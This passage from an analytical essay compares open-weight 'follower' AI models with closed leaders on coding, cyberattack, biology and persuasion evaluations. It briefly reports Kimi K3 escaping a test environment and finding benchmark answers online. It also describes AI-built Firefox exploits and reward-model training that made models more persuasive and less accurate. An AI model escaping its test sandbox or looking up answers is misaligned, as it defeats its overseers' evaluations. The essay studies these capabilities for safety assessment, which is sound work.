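Factual recall is harder to compare. Moonshot gave its models questions designed to provoke mistakes, split the answers into separate claims and counted the false ones. The share of false claims fell from 23.4 percent for K3 to 8.3 percent for K3.1 Pro, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A model can lower this share without learning any facts. If it makes 77 true claims and 23 false ones, then learns to leave out 16 of the false ones, the share drops from 23 percent to 8.

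K3.1 Pro scored 9 points below Opus 5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. The result is indirect evidence about the model's knowledge, because many of the exam's questions require specialist knowledge.

#### Coding and long projects

In coding, the evidence fits the expected pattern better. K3.1 Pro was roughly level with Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ahead of it on SWE-Marathon. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a long internal project with a goal the model could measure. K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking and improved the controller over 167 rounds of work, until a simulated person who had been collapsing within seconds could walk for 11.2 seconds.

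On sudo L7, the test of engineering judgment, K3.1 Pro scored a third as high as Claude Sonnet 5.5. So within the same field, the model keeps up on work graded by tests but falls far behind on work judged by experts. In cyberattack skills, where success is often easy to confirm, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag of open models at four to seven months in July (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

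#### Professional work

Kimi K3 had already come close to the leaders on professional tasks that Moonshot couldn't have seen in advance. In Artificial Analysis' private test AA-Briefcase, a model works through large collections of files and produces spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives K3 an Elo rating of 1543, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1574. K3 met 51 percent of the rubric criteria and Fable met 56 percent, but their analysis was about equally good.

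K3 was weaker at presentation, where its rating of 1471 was far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 1660. At that gap, Sol's work would win about 75 percent of comparisons with K3's. Presentation is more a matter of taste than the other two measures, so this fits the claim that followers do worse without a checker. But Opus 4.8 scored only 1492, so a leading American model was nearly as weak.

The Kimi models also use a lot of computation to get these results. K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. K3.1 Pro might score lower if all the models had equal computing budgets.

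#### Uneven leaders

Leading models can also be uneven across domains. Epoch also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. The 6-point difference between Astra's scores in these two checkable fields is almost as large as the average gap between open and closed models.

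Its successor is uneven too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. Differences this large between fields may simply reflect what each developer chose to work on.

### Public tests and private ones

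Some of the followers' success on checkable tasks could come from preparing for public tests. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, which predates Kimi K3, estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers aren't supposed to see. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later, in January 2025. The estimates are based on about 110 such pairs.

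Preparation of this kind can look like an effect of verifiability, because checkable tasks are easier to turn into public benchmarks. Suppose a follower is 8 months behind at everything, and preparation makes it look 4 months closer on any public test. If 80 percent of the tests of checkable work are public, but only 20 percent of the tests of judgment are, the follower will appear, on average, 4.8 months behind on checkable work and 7.2 months behind on judgment, even though checkers made no difference to its ability.

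Most of the private benchmarks, including FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and METR's software tasks, are also checkable, which helps separate these effects. A lack of checkers can't explain a lag of 8 to 10 months on tests like these. The analysts also found a larger lag in reasoning than in other categories, but all three of their reasoning benchmarks were private, so they couldn't tell whether the larger lag arose because the tests measured reasoning or because they were private.

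The difference between public and private tests may be smaller than it appears. To protect their questions, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the original. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which makes it more likely that a closed model reaches a given score first by chance. Some private benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI, for instance, has had access to FrontierMath problems. Kimi K3 also came second on AA-Briefcase, so a follower can do well on a test it hasn't seen.

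The analysts speculate, however, that the lag could be longer in everyday use than on any benchmark, because large closed labs have more business customers, more varied data and less need to focus on benchmark scores.

### Copying, practice or computing power

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, and people who study them disagree about why. Late in the summer of 2026, American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation, and for about two months no Chinese flagship attracted much attention. Some observers took this lull as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). 佘 argues that they were wrong, because K3.1 Pro improved so much with the defenses in place. Moonshot credits its own architecture for the earlier jump to K3.

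K3.1 Pro is not a clean counterexample, however, because Moonshot made it by training K3 further, so it retains anything K3 learned from other companies' models. A developer can also keep using answers it collected before the defenses improved. In July, scaling01 had noted that Chinese labs' scores on the Intelligence Index had been rising faster than American labs' since about the autumn of 2025, despite the Americans' advantages in computing power, data and talent. Distillation could explain this, but scaling01 also suggests that following a known approach is easier than finding one, and that the index's tests are unusually easy to train for.

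#### The case for reinforcement learning

A rival view is that copying only gets a model started, and reinforcement learning against a checker produces the large gains. The hard parts would then be building varied practice environments and checkers that resist hacking, and a lab trying to catch up would have to do both itself. DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning without examples to copy.

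On this view, losing access to Claude would make training more expensive but wouldn't stop it. American labs already pay doctors, lawyers and mathematicians for worked solutions, and Chinese labs could do the same. This is compatible with Lambert's view that distillation is useful mainly for entering new domains.

K3.1 Pro offers a partial test because it shares K3's base model but used much more computation in later training. Moonshot says it trained the model with reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once. Artificial Analysis tested both models.

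| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 13 | 67 | 54 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 58 | 73 | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47 | 52 | 5 |
| CritPt | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59 | 61 | 2 |

The gains range from 2 points to 54, though Moonshot describes them as consistent across domains. The extra training helped most with long sequences of actions in which the model can see the result of each step. It helped little on the physics benchmark CritPt, even though the answers can be checked. A likely reason is that a student learns nothing from a problem it always fails, and research-level physics problems with known answers are scarce. Later training can also include copied examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

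#### The case for computing power

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that computing power matters most. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A follower can invent better methods, imitate the leaders' methods or train on their models' outputs, but the leaders can also invent and imitate, and they can run more experiments. Training on a leader's outputs is the only approach that clearly favors the follower. Epoch guesses that it cuts the computing power needed for broad abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

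The savings are much larger in some fields than in others, which could produce an uneven profile even without checkers. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, the 7-billion-weight student retained 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 69 percent on the science test GPQA. Both tests have answer keys, so the difference must have another cause. GPQA requires more knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. Epoch observes that OpenAI's "mini" models also often do worse at recalling facts. Difficulty matters too, since the same student retained only 70 percent of R1's score on AIME, which has harder problems than most of those in MATH.

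Computing power can't be the whole explanation. Amazon owns more of it than almost any other company, yet its open model Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when Amazon released the weights on December 1. Ergo scored 323 on the Progress Index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have devoted only a small share of its resources to Ergo, but being rich evidently doesn't automatically put a developer ahead.

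Reinforcement learning is the most plausible cause of K3.1 Pro's recent gains in coding and office work. The model still lags in physics and other specialist subjects, seemingly more because it lacks knowledge and computing power, which a checker can't supply. Distillation may have contributed to both K3 and K3.1 Pro, but there is too little public evidence to estimate how much.

### A lead without a known teacher

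Like Kimi K2, K3.1 Pro has no known teacher, so its lead over Opus 5.5 on some tests doesn't show that a student has passed its teacher. Opus 5.5 came out in September, two months after K3, so it can't have taught K3 and had little time to teach K3.1 Pro. Anthropic counted Moonshot's exchanges with Claude between March and July, but the count doesn't show which answers Moonshot trained on.

According to Raschka, Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, was the first publicly available closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's score on the Progress Index. If Moonshot's teachers were the public Claude models of March to July, K3.1 Pro has overtaken all of them on that index. Its strength in coding and office work could explain this even if it is still behind them in physics or engineering judgment. Moonshot might also have learned from newer models after July.

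A deficit is just as hard to interpret. K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 7 points on CritPt but may still be better at physics than any model it learned from.

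## Cyberattack skills, where a computer can check the result

Breaking into computers is the easiest to check of the AI abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. A program can check within seconds whether a model has entered a test system, and developers can set up many practice systems. If good checkers let student models improve without a stronger teacher, the effect should be visible in their cyberattack skills.

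### How a machine scores an attack

The simplest exercises are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag," as AISI explains. The checker only has to compare the model's answer with the real flag. No model will guess a flag of 32 random characters, but a model can sometimes guess a competition answer between 0 and 999. The answer can still leak. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online.

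Harder tests give partial credit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can write exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of security flaws, or vulnerabilities. It presents 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and records how far a model gets with each, from causing a crash to running any code. The British and American government institutes that test AI found that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in July without reaching the last stage on any task (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A reward for complete success alone would have been zero on all 41 tasks, so reinforcement learning would have had no successes to learn from. Credit for the earlier stages would have separated the better attempts from the worse ones.

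Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, step by step. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

A program can confirm a break-in even when the people who built the test range knew of no way in, though it can't confirm that a system is safe. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, and a security review found no known way in. Yet *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved it in every completed run.

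Practice material is also plentiful. A developer can create a task by restoring a program to its state before a security fix, as with ordinary bugs. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, needed more practice environments for its GLM-5.3 model than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a separate grader agent that confirmed each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Zhipu counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. This test catches the worst graders but can't rule out loopholes that neither example exposes.

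### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox fixes

GLM-5.3 has also succeeded against real software. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser in the source code before shipping them to users. This creates a "patch gap" in which an attacker can study the fix while users still have the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap.

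The model received a particular version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the public code changes since that version's release. Epoch first told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users, and it then worked without further help, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). To succeed, it had to produce a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page opened. Success is easy to confirm by checking whether the file arrived.

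GLM-5.3 successfully exploited all six versions of Firefox that were current between September 17 and October 26. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that the work took 12 to 48 hours and that each attack also used an unpublished vulnerability. Mozilla fixed that vulnerability in Firefox 159 on October 27, after receiving a warning.

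The model probably didn't memorize these answers, since all six versions were released after it was. But the six successes are not independent, because the same unpublished flaw contributed to each. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic announced in April, had already shown the same kind of skill. Anthropic reported that it built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox security fixes. That result can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic counted successes fix by fix, while GLM-5.3 could choose which fixes to work on. A model with an independent 8-in-18 chance on each fix would succeed with at least one of five about 95 percent of the time. The two tests also had different goals.

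### What Moonshot's data cuts removed

While making Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting vulnerabilities as its later training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in the training text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed the security material from both and kept the general coding work.

Andreas Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier* (2026) describes the test Moonshot used to measure the effect. The model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed vulnerability. It passes if it can run code of its own choosing on the target. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for Kimi K3.

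The released model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the full training added, or about five-sixths. The most natural explanation is that much of the skill comes from general programming ability. K3.1 Pro's general coding practice trained it to read unfamiliar code and predict what it will do, which is necessary for finding a flaw in a large program. The same practice trained it to try something, read the result and try again, which it must do many times to turn the flaw into an exploit.

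The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which is a larger effect than the drop in its success rate might suggest. The comparison also doesn't completely isolate general coding ability, because K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which had already been trained, and no filter removes every discussion of security from a large collection of code. Both figures come from Moonshot's private test, and allowing three attempts raises a model's success rate. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, 81 percent in three attempts would correspond to about 43 percent in one.

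The result still matters for attempts to stop followers from copying this skill. The public versions of leading American models have safeguards against cyber misuse, which make it harder to collect their answers to hacking questions. The Decoder suggested in July that this might explain why Kimi K3's exploit skills lagged behind its coding and general ability. K3.1 Pro then improved greatly with the same base model, even after Moonshot removed the security material. A follower that can't copy a teacher's hacking may therefore learn much of the skill from coding practice alone.

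### Before and after practice

Unlike Moonshot, Zhipu had GLM-5.3 practice security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu still called the resulting skills "emergent," a word that usually describes abilities a developer did not train for.

GLM-5.3 shares a base model with its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes all the improvement to later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The government institutes measured GLM-5.2 at 24 percent on ExploitBench, and Zhipu measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4 percent, so some of the gain could come from different test conditions. Zhipu's later training also included far more than security exercises. Kimi K3's rise from 33.3 to 90.5 percent has the same limitation, although in that case one company ran the same test on both models.

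Neither student has a known teacher, so these scores can't show whether either has passed one. Zhipu's figures do show a follower roughly level with the leaders at one kind of task and well behind at another. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the scores below, though Axios names the Anthropic model as Fable 5.

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
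|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known vulnerabilities | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

A machine can check all three, so the lack of a checker can't explain the gap in building exploits. That work takes more steps, which gives a weaker model more chances to fail.

Zhipu also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. A follower that finds a real flaw nobody had reported can confirm it by experiment and add it to its practice set, without needing a teacher to supply it.

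### What the government tests found

The British and American institutes tested several open-weight models in the second half of 2026. The table gives their joint July results for Kimi K3 and AISI's December results for K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score (July) | Kimi K3: 32% | Leading US models: 76% |
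| ExploitBench, last stage reached (July) | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Leading US models: 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average progress (July) | Kimi K3: step 17 of 32 | Leading US models: step 28.5 |
| Doing Life, complete attacks (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced, complete attacks (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 of 10 | Mythos 5: 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, complete attacks (December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0 of 12 | Mythos 5: 0 of 12 |

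In Doing Life, the model starts inside a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, and a complete attack takes 23 steps. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network with no password. With so few attempts, K3.1 Pro's apparent lead could easily be chance, but the two models were clearly close. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test. It ran Kimi as Moonshot released it, and Kimi never refused. Each successful run cost about $42.

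Mythos 5 came out in June, about four and a half months before K3.1 Pro. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July, when it estimated four to seven months. Closed models have since improved, and the GPT-6 Astra models can solve the range that neither Mythos 5 nor K3.1 Pro could. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, on an index made mostly of exploit-development tests. AISI's December tests did not cover exploit development, which may explain part of the difference.

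Followers are on average about four months behind the leaders overall, and by either estimate they are at least that far behind in cyberattack skills. Good checkers have helped them improve quickly, but the leaders can use the same checkers.

### Attacks that a machine cannot score

AISI's ranges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. They have no defenders who respond, and a model loses no points for setting off alarms. Both Doing Life ranges contain a route that their designers planted, and none of the three new ranges includes cloud services.

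Staying undetected is hard to score because an intruder seldom learns whether anyone noticed. A range could subtract points whenever its monitoring software raises an alert, but a student trained that way would learn to avoid that software. A real security team might use different tools, or might notice the intruder and watch quietly for a week before acting, which would look like success to the attacker during that week.

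There is also no quick way to check whether a target was well chosen. A program can confirm that a model copied a company's files, but not that the files were worth stealing. That may become clear only months later, if at all. An attacker, like a researcher choosing a project, has to commit time before knowing what the work will be worth.

Long attacks against human defenders who respond are partly checkable, because the attacker either keeps its access or loses it. But each trial could occupy a skilled defensive team for days. A developer could use AI defenders instead, though its student might learn their particular weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that K3's remaining disadvantage lay less in basic knowledge than in working reliably over long periods and recovering from setbacks. AISI is more cautious about its own results. Its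 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that when a run stalls, testers can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task.

### A follower without a teacher

A follower that lost access to stronger models could probably keep getting better at finding and exploiting flaws, because it would already have a capable starting model, a large supply of old vulnerabilities and checks that don't depend on anyone's judgment. Practice would also be affordable. AISI estimated that a long range run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at advertised prices. At that rate, the 153,600 attempts in the medical training run described earlier would cost about $7 million, and a developer running its own model would pay less.

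I doubt such a follower would catch up. It would have to reach each new level through its own experiments, while leaders with more chips did the same from a better starting point. Losing its teachers might also slow its progress in general coding, which much of its hacking skill seems to depend on. We can't tell from K3.1 Pro how large that slowdown would be, because Moonshot built it on a model that may have learned from Claude.

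Neither a follower nor a leader would have an easy source of feedback on stealth, target selection or long contests with defenders. The most direct way to get it is to carry out real attacks and observe the results, which a criminal group or an intelligence agency might be more willing to do than an AI company.

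## Biology and persuasion, where checks need a laboratory or an audience

A program can confirm within seconds that a model has broken into a computer system. Someone has to run an experiment to check whether a model's biology advice works, and people have to hear its arguments to show whether they persuade. These checks are too slow, costly or noisy for a student model to use like an answer key.

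### Written tests and work at the bench

Written exams are an easy way to check a model's knowledge of biology. Virologists wrote and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover practical laboratory problems. In the usual format, each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the model must pick all the true ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question once in 1,024, so a right answer usually reflects knowledge.

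An earlier study cited in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that by 2025 the leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions within their own specialties. The questions are hard even for specialists, who scored 21.1 percent on the 107 that need no image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report cautions that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

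Zhang and colleagues also tested whether beginners could gain such knowledge from models. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology eight sets of written and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could consult AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the people using them.

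The advantage mostly disappeared in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, run by the research group Active Site. For eight weeks, 153 beginners worked alone on five harmless tasks that required skills also needed for dangerous work. Half had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off, and half had only the internet. The staff who graded the results did not know who had used AI.

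Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, asking ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a three-day experiment (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*).

| Trial | People | What counted as success | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 10 | The whole experiment, on the first attempt | 60% | 20% |
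| Active Site | 153 | All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Active Site | 153 | Growing healthy cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. At Los Alamos, 3 of 5 people succeeded with AI and 1 of 5 without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that favorable to AI about a quarter of the time.

The Active Site trial can't rule out a modest benefit either. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

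#### What the beginners got wrong

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later study by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks, found that a lack of practical laboratory skill, which text can't supply, was only part of the problem. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list of 17, which required no laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having solved this step because the right pieces were among those they requested. The later study checked which pieces people had actually used and found that only 29 had combined the right pieces with the right method.

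Twelve people completed that task at the bench, which is 21 percent of the 56 or 41 percent of the 29. Those 29 may also have been more capable than the other participants, so better advice might not have raised the others to the same success rate. But the models often gave wrong answers to a question that a program could have checked, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

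Training on written tests alone should therefore help with the laboratory steps that people can do on paper, but it wouldn't necessarily make a model useful to a beginner. Experts write exam questions in precise technical language, while a beginner may leave out the crucial detail and then fail to notice a wrong answer. Exams also don't test whether instructions fit the equipment available. While preparing the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues found that one version of ChatGPT's instructions to volunteers repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none.

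A developer could instead use laboratory success as the reward, but a trial like Active Site's would produce too few scores. Its participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, which yielded one comparison between people with and without AI, while a training run needs many thousands of separate scores.

### A laboratory in the loop

It is much cheaper to have a model propose experiments and let skilled people or robots run them. OpenAI has done this twice with GPT-5. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt to improve a standard way of copying DNA. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a search for a cheaper mixture for making proteins without living cells.

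| | With Red Queen Bio | With Ginkgo Bioworks |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 5, plus a separate single round | 6 |
| Experiments | 57 | Over 36,000 |
| Time per round | 1 to 2 days per experiment cycle | About a month |
| Who did the laboratory work | Scientists | Robots, with human help |
| Gain | 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA | 40% lower cost of making a protein |

The monthly figure comes from R&D World's report that the Ginkgo project took six months. GPT-5 beat the previous lowest cost after three rounds and two months, once it had a computer and access to relevant papers. The new mixtures also yielded 27 percent more protein, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

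Both projects worked on problems with unusually good checks. Each had a single number to improve, and measuring it took at most a day or two. The results were still noisy. In the Red Queen project, scientists measured each variant once in the first screen, and when they retested the eight best, many showed smaller effects, just as the luckiest of several training runs would score lower if repeated. The Ginkgo result covers only one protein and one production system.

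GPT-5 improved its proposals by reading earlier results, a much lighter use of feedback than reinforcement learning. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested how much models gain from this when choosing which genes to test next. Every model did worse when the researchers hid the outcomes of earlier rounds, so the models were learning from them. A system trained specifically to adapt to results did better than any of these models.

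The delay between rounds would limit full reinforcement learning more than the number of experiments would. The medical training run described earlier graded 153,600 answers in 300 steps. At the Ginkgo project's pace, that many experiments would take a little over two years. But each training step depends on the one before it, so 300 steps would take 25 years at a month each, or 20 months at two days each. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) also contrasts biology with mathematics, where checks are almost free and immediate.

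#### Who could run one

Customers operate Ginkgo's cloud laboratory remotely through software, so a follower wouldn't have to build its own. The follower would have to pay to use the laboratory, and the owner could see its orders. Drug companies, large universities and governments also have laboratories. A small group would find laboratory work harder, since even Ginkgo's robots needed experienced people to handle materials and fix procedures.

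Building an automated laboratory is slow. *LabApprentice* (2026) cites a project that spent over a year getting one mobile robot to work with ordinary instruments. The paper proposes using the instruments to check each step, for example using a balance to confirm that a robot has dispensed the right amount. This would help a developer find which step of a failed experiment went wrong, which a single score at the end doesn't show.

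A robot can be a useful checker even if it is worse at lab work than a scientist. In a test during the Red Queen project, a robot produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did, but it found that the new method beat the old one by a factor of 2.1, close to the 2.4 that people found. Training mostly depends on identifying the better of two attempts, which the robot did correctly.

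Old experiments are another source of checks, because laboratories can reuse recorded results as an answer key. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) turns 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics into a test. A model sees the records that existed at the time and chooses the next experiment, and a grader compares its choice with the laboratory's. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 percent of the criteria. Models interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. The test is limited by its answer key, since the laboratory's decision may not have been the best one.

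OpenAI built a similar test from private laboratory data. Its specialist biology model scored 63.2 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8 percent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. Whoever owns such records can train on them at almost no further cost. A follower can't get these records by distillation, just as it can't get a company's failed AI experiments that way.

#### Can simulation replace the laboratory?

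A simulator would remove most of the delay and cost. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) describes developers using "virtual cells," models that predict how a cell will respond to a change, as soft checkers in place of experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) takes a similar shortcut in AI research. A model uses records of real experiments to predict how much a proposed training method would help, and its prediction becomes the reward.

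These simulators are only as accurate as the experiments behind them. *VCWorld* (Wei, Ma et al., 2025) notes that patchy data and differences between batches of experiments limit how well virtual cells predict new cases. Simulated robots have a similar problem, and *LabVLA* (2026) says its simulated bench leaves out factors such as contamination, drifting equipment and varying chemicals. A student trained against a simulator will also learn to exploit its errors, as students do with any learned judge.

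A simulator is more useful for deciding what to test. Suppose one proposal in 100 works, and a simulator accepts 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad. About 7.5 percent of the accepted proposals will work, so a laboratory would need around 13 experiments per success instead of 100. It would still have to test the accepted proposals to find out which ones work.

Harmful aims create another obstacle to checking, which robots and simulators don't remove. A developer can test harmless stand-ins for the skills an attack requires, but it can't measure whether the whole attack would work without preparing one.

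### An audience as the checker

Persuasion needs no equipment, just people willing to talk. The largest study, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a percentage scale, talked with a model that was trying to change their minds, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect as

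persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in a control group

If the control group ended at 50 and the persuaded group at 59, the effect would be 9 points. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers then tried two ways of making open models more persuasive. The first was to train models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which is rejection sampling with an audience as the checker. This raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

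In the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move a person's opinion. The open model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B, small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Noise probably explains some of the difference between the two methods. A person may change their answer because the argument was good, because they had barely thought about the issue, or because they moved the slider carelessly. One conversation is therefore a weak check, and a set of successful conversations will include many that succeeded by luck. A reward model fitted to tens of thousands of conversations can average out much of this noise.

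#### Whether the student caught up by itself

A small open model matched a leading one, using information from the audience that copying did not provide. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, trained on conversations between people and GPT-4o. Like the student writers trained on Claude's critiques, the small model therefore relied on a leading model's judgment, corrected by human reactions.

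The small model also had 12 tries at each reply, while GPT-4o had one. This matters less than it would in mathematics, because leading models gained little from the same treatment, 0.63 points on average across two experiments. A more serious limit is that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was not the best persuader. The March 2025 version scored 11.8 points to the older version's 8.6, so Llama had caught up with a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. The reward model also only selected among Llama's replies and didn't change its weights, so a developer would still have to train on the selected replies to get a student that could persuade as well on its first try.

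People can act as a model's audience even if it is more persuasive than they are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was better than even elite debaters, including four world champions, at changing people's minds in written conversation. A developer would therefore gain little from training a model on experts' example arguments, but ordinary listeners can still show which of two arguments is more persuasive.

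#### What the audience doesn't check

Choosing replies with the reward model reduced the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, whereas copying successful conversations had raised it by 4.9 points. The newer, more persuasive GPT-4o had a share 12.5 points lower than the older version.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and that models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. Lying itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Listeners were swayed by the amount of information and couldn't check most of it in nine minutes. A developer could add a fact-checker to the reward, but a developer who wanted only to win votes would have little reason to.

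The ratings also don't measure behavior such as voting. They record what paid participants said shortly after a conversation, and unpaid people may not spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. Companies whose chatbots already talk with hundreds of millions of people a week could most easily learn what persuades people outside a survey. A campaign could hire participants as the researchers did, and it could keep using a reward model after their participation ended.

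### Ranking the dangerous domains

The table ranks four domains from easiest to hardest to check, using the same properties as the earlier comparison of tasks.

| Domain | What the check covers | Error rate | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
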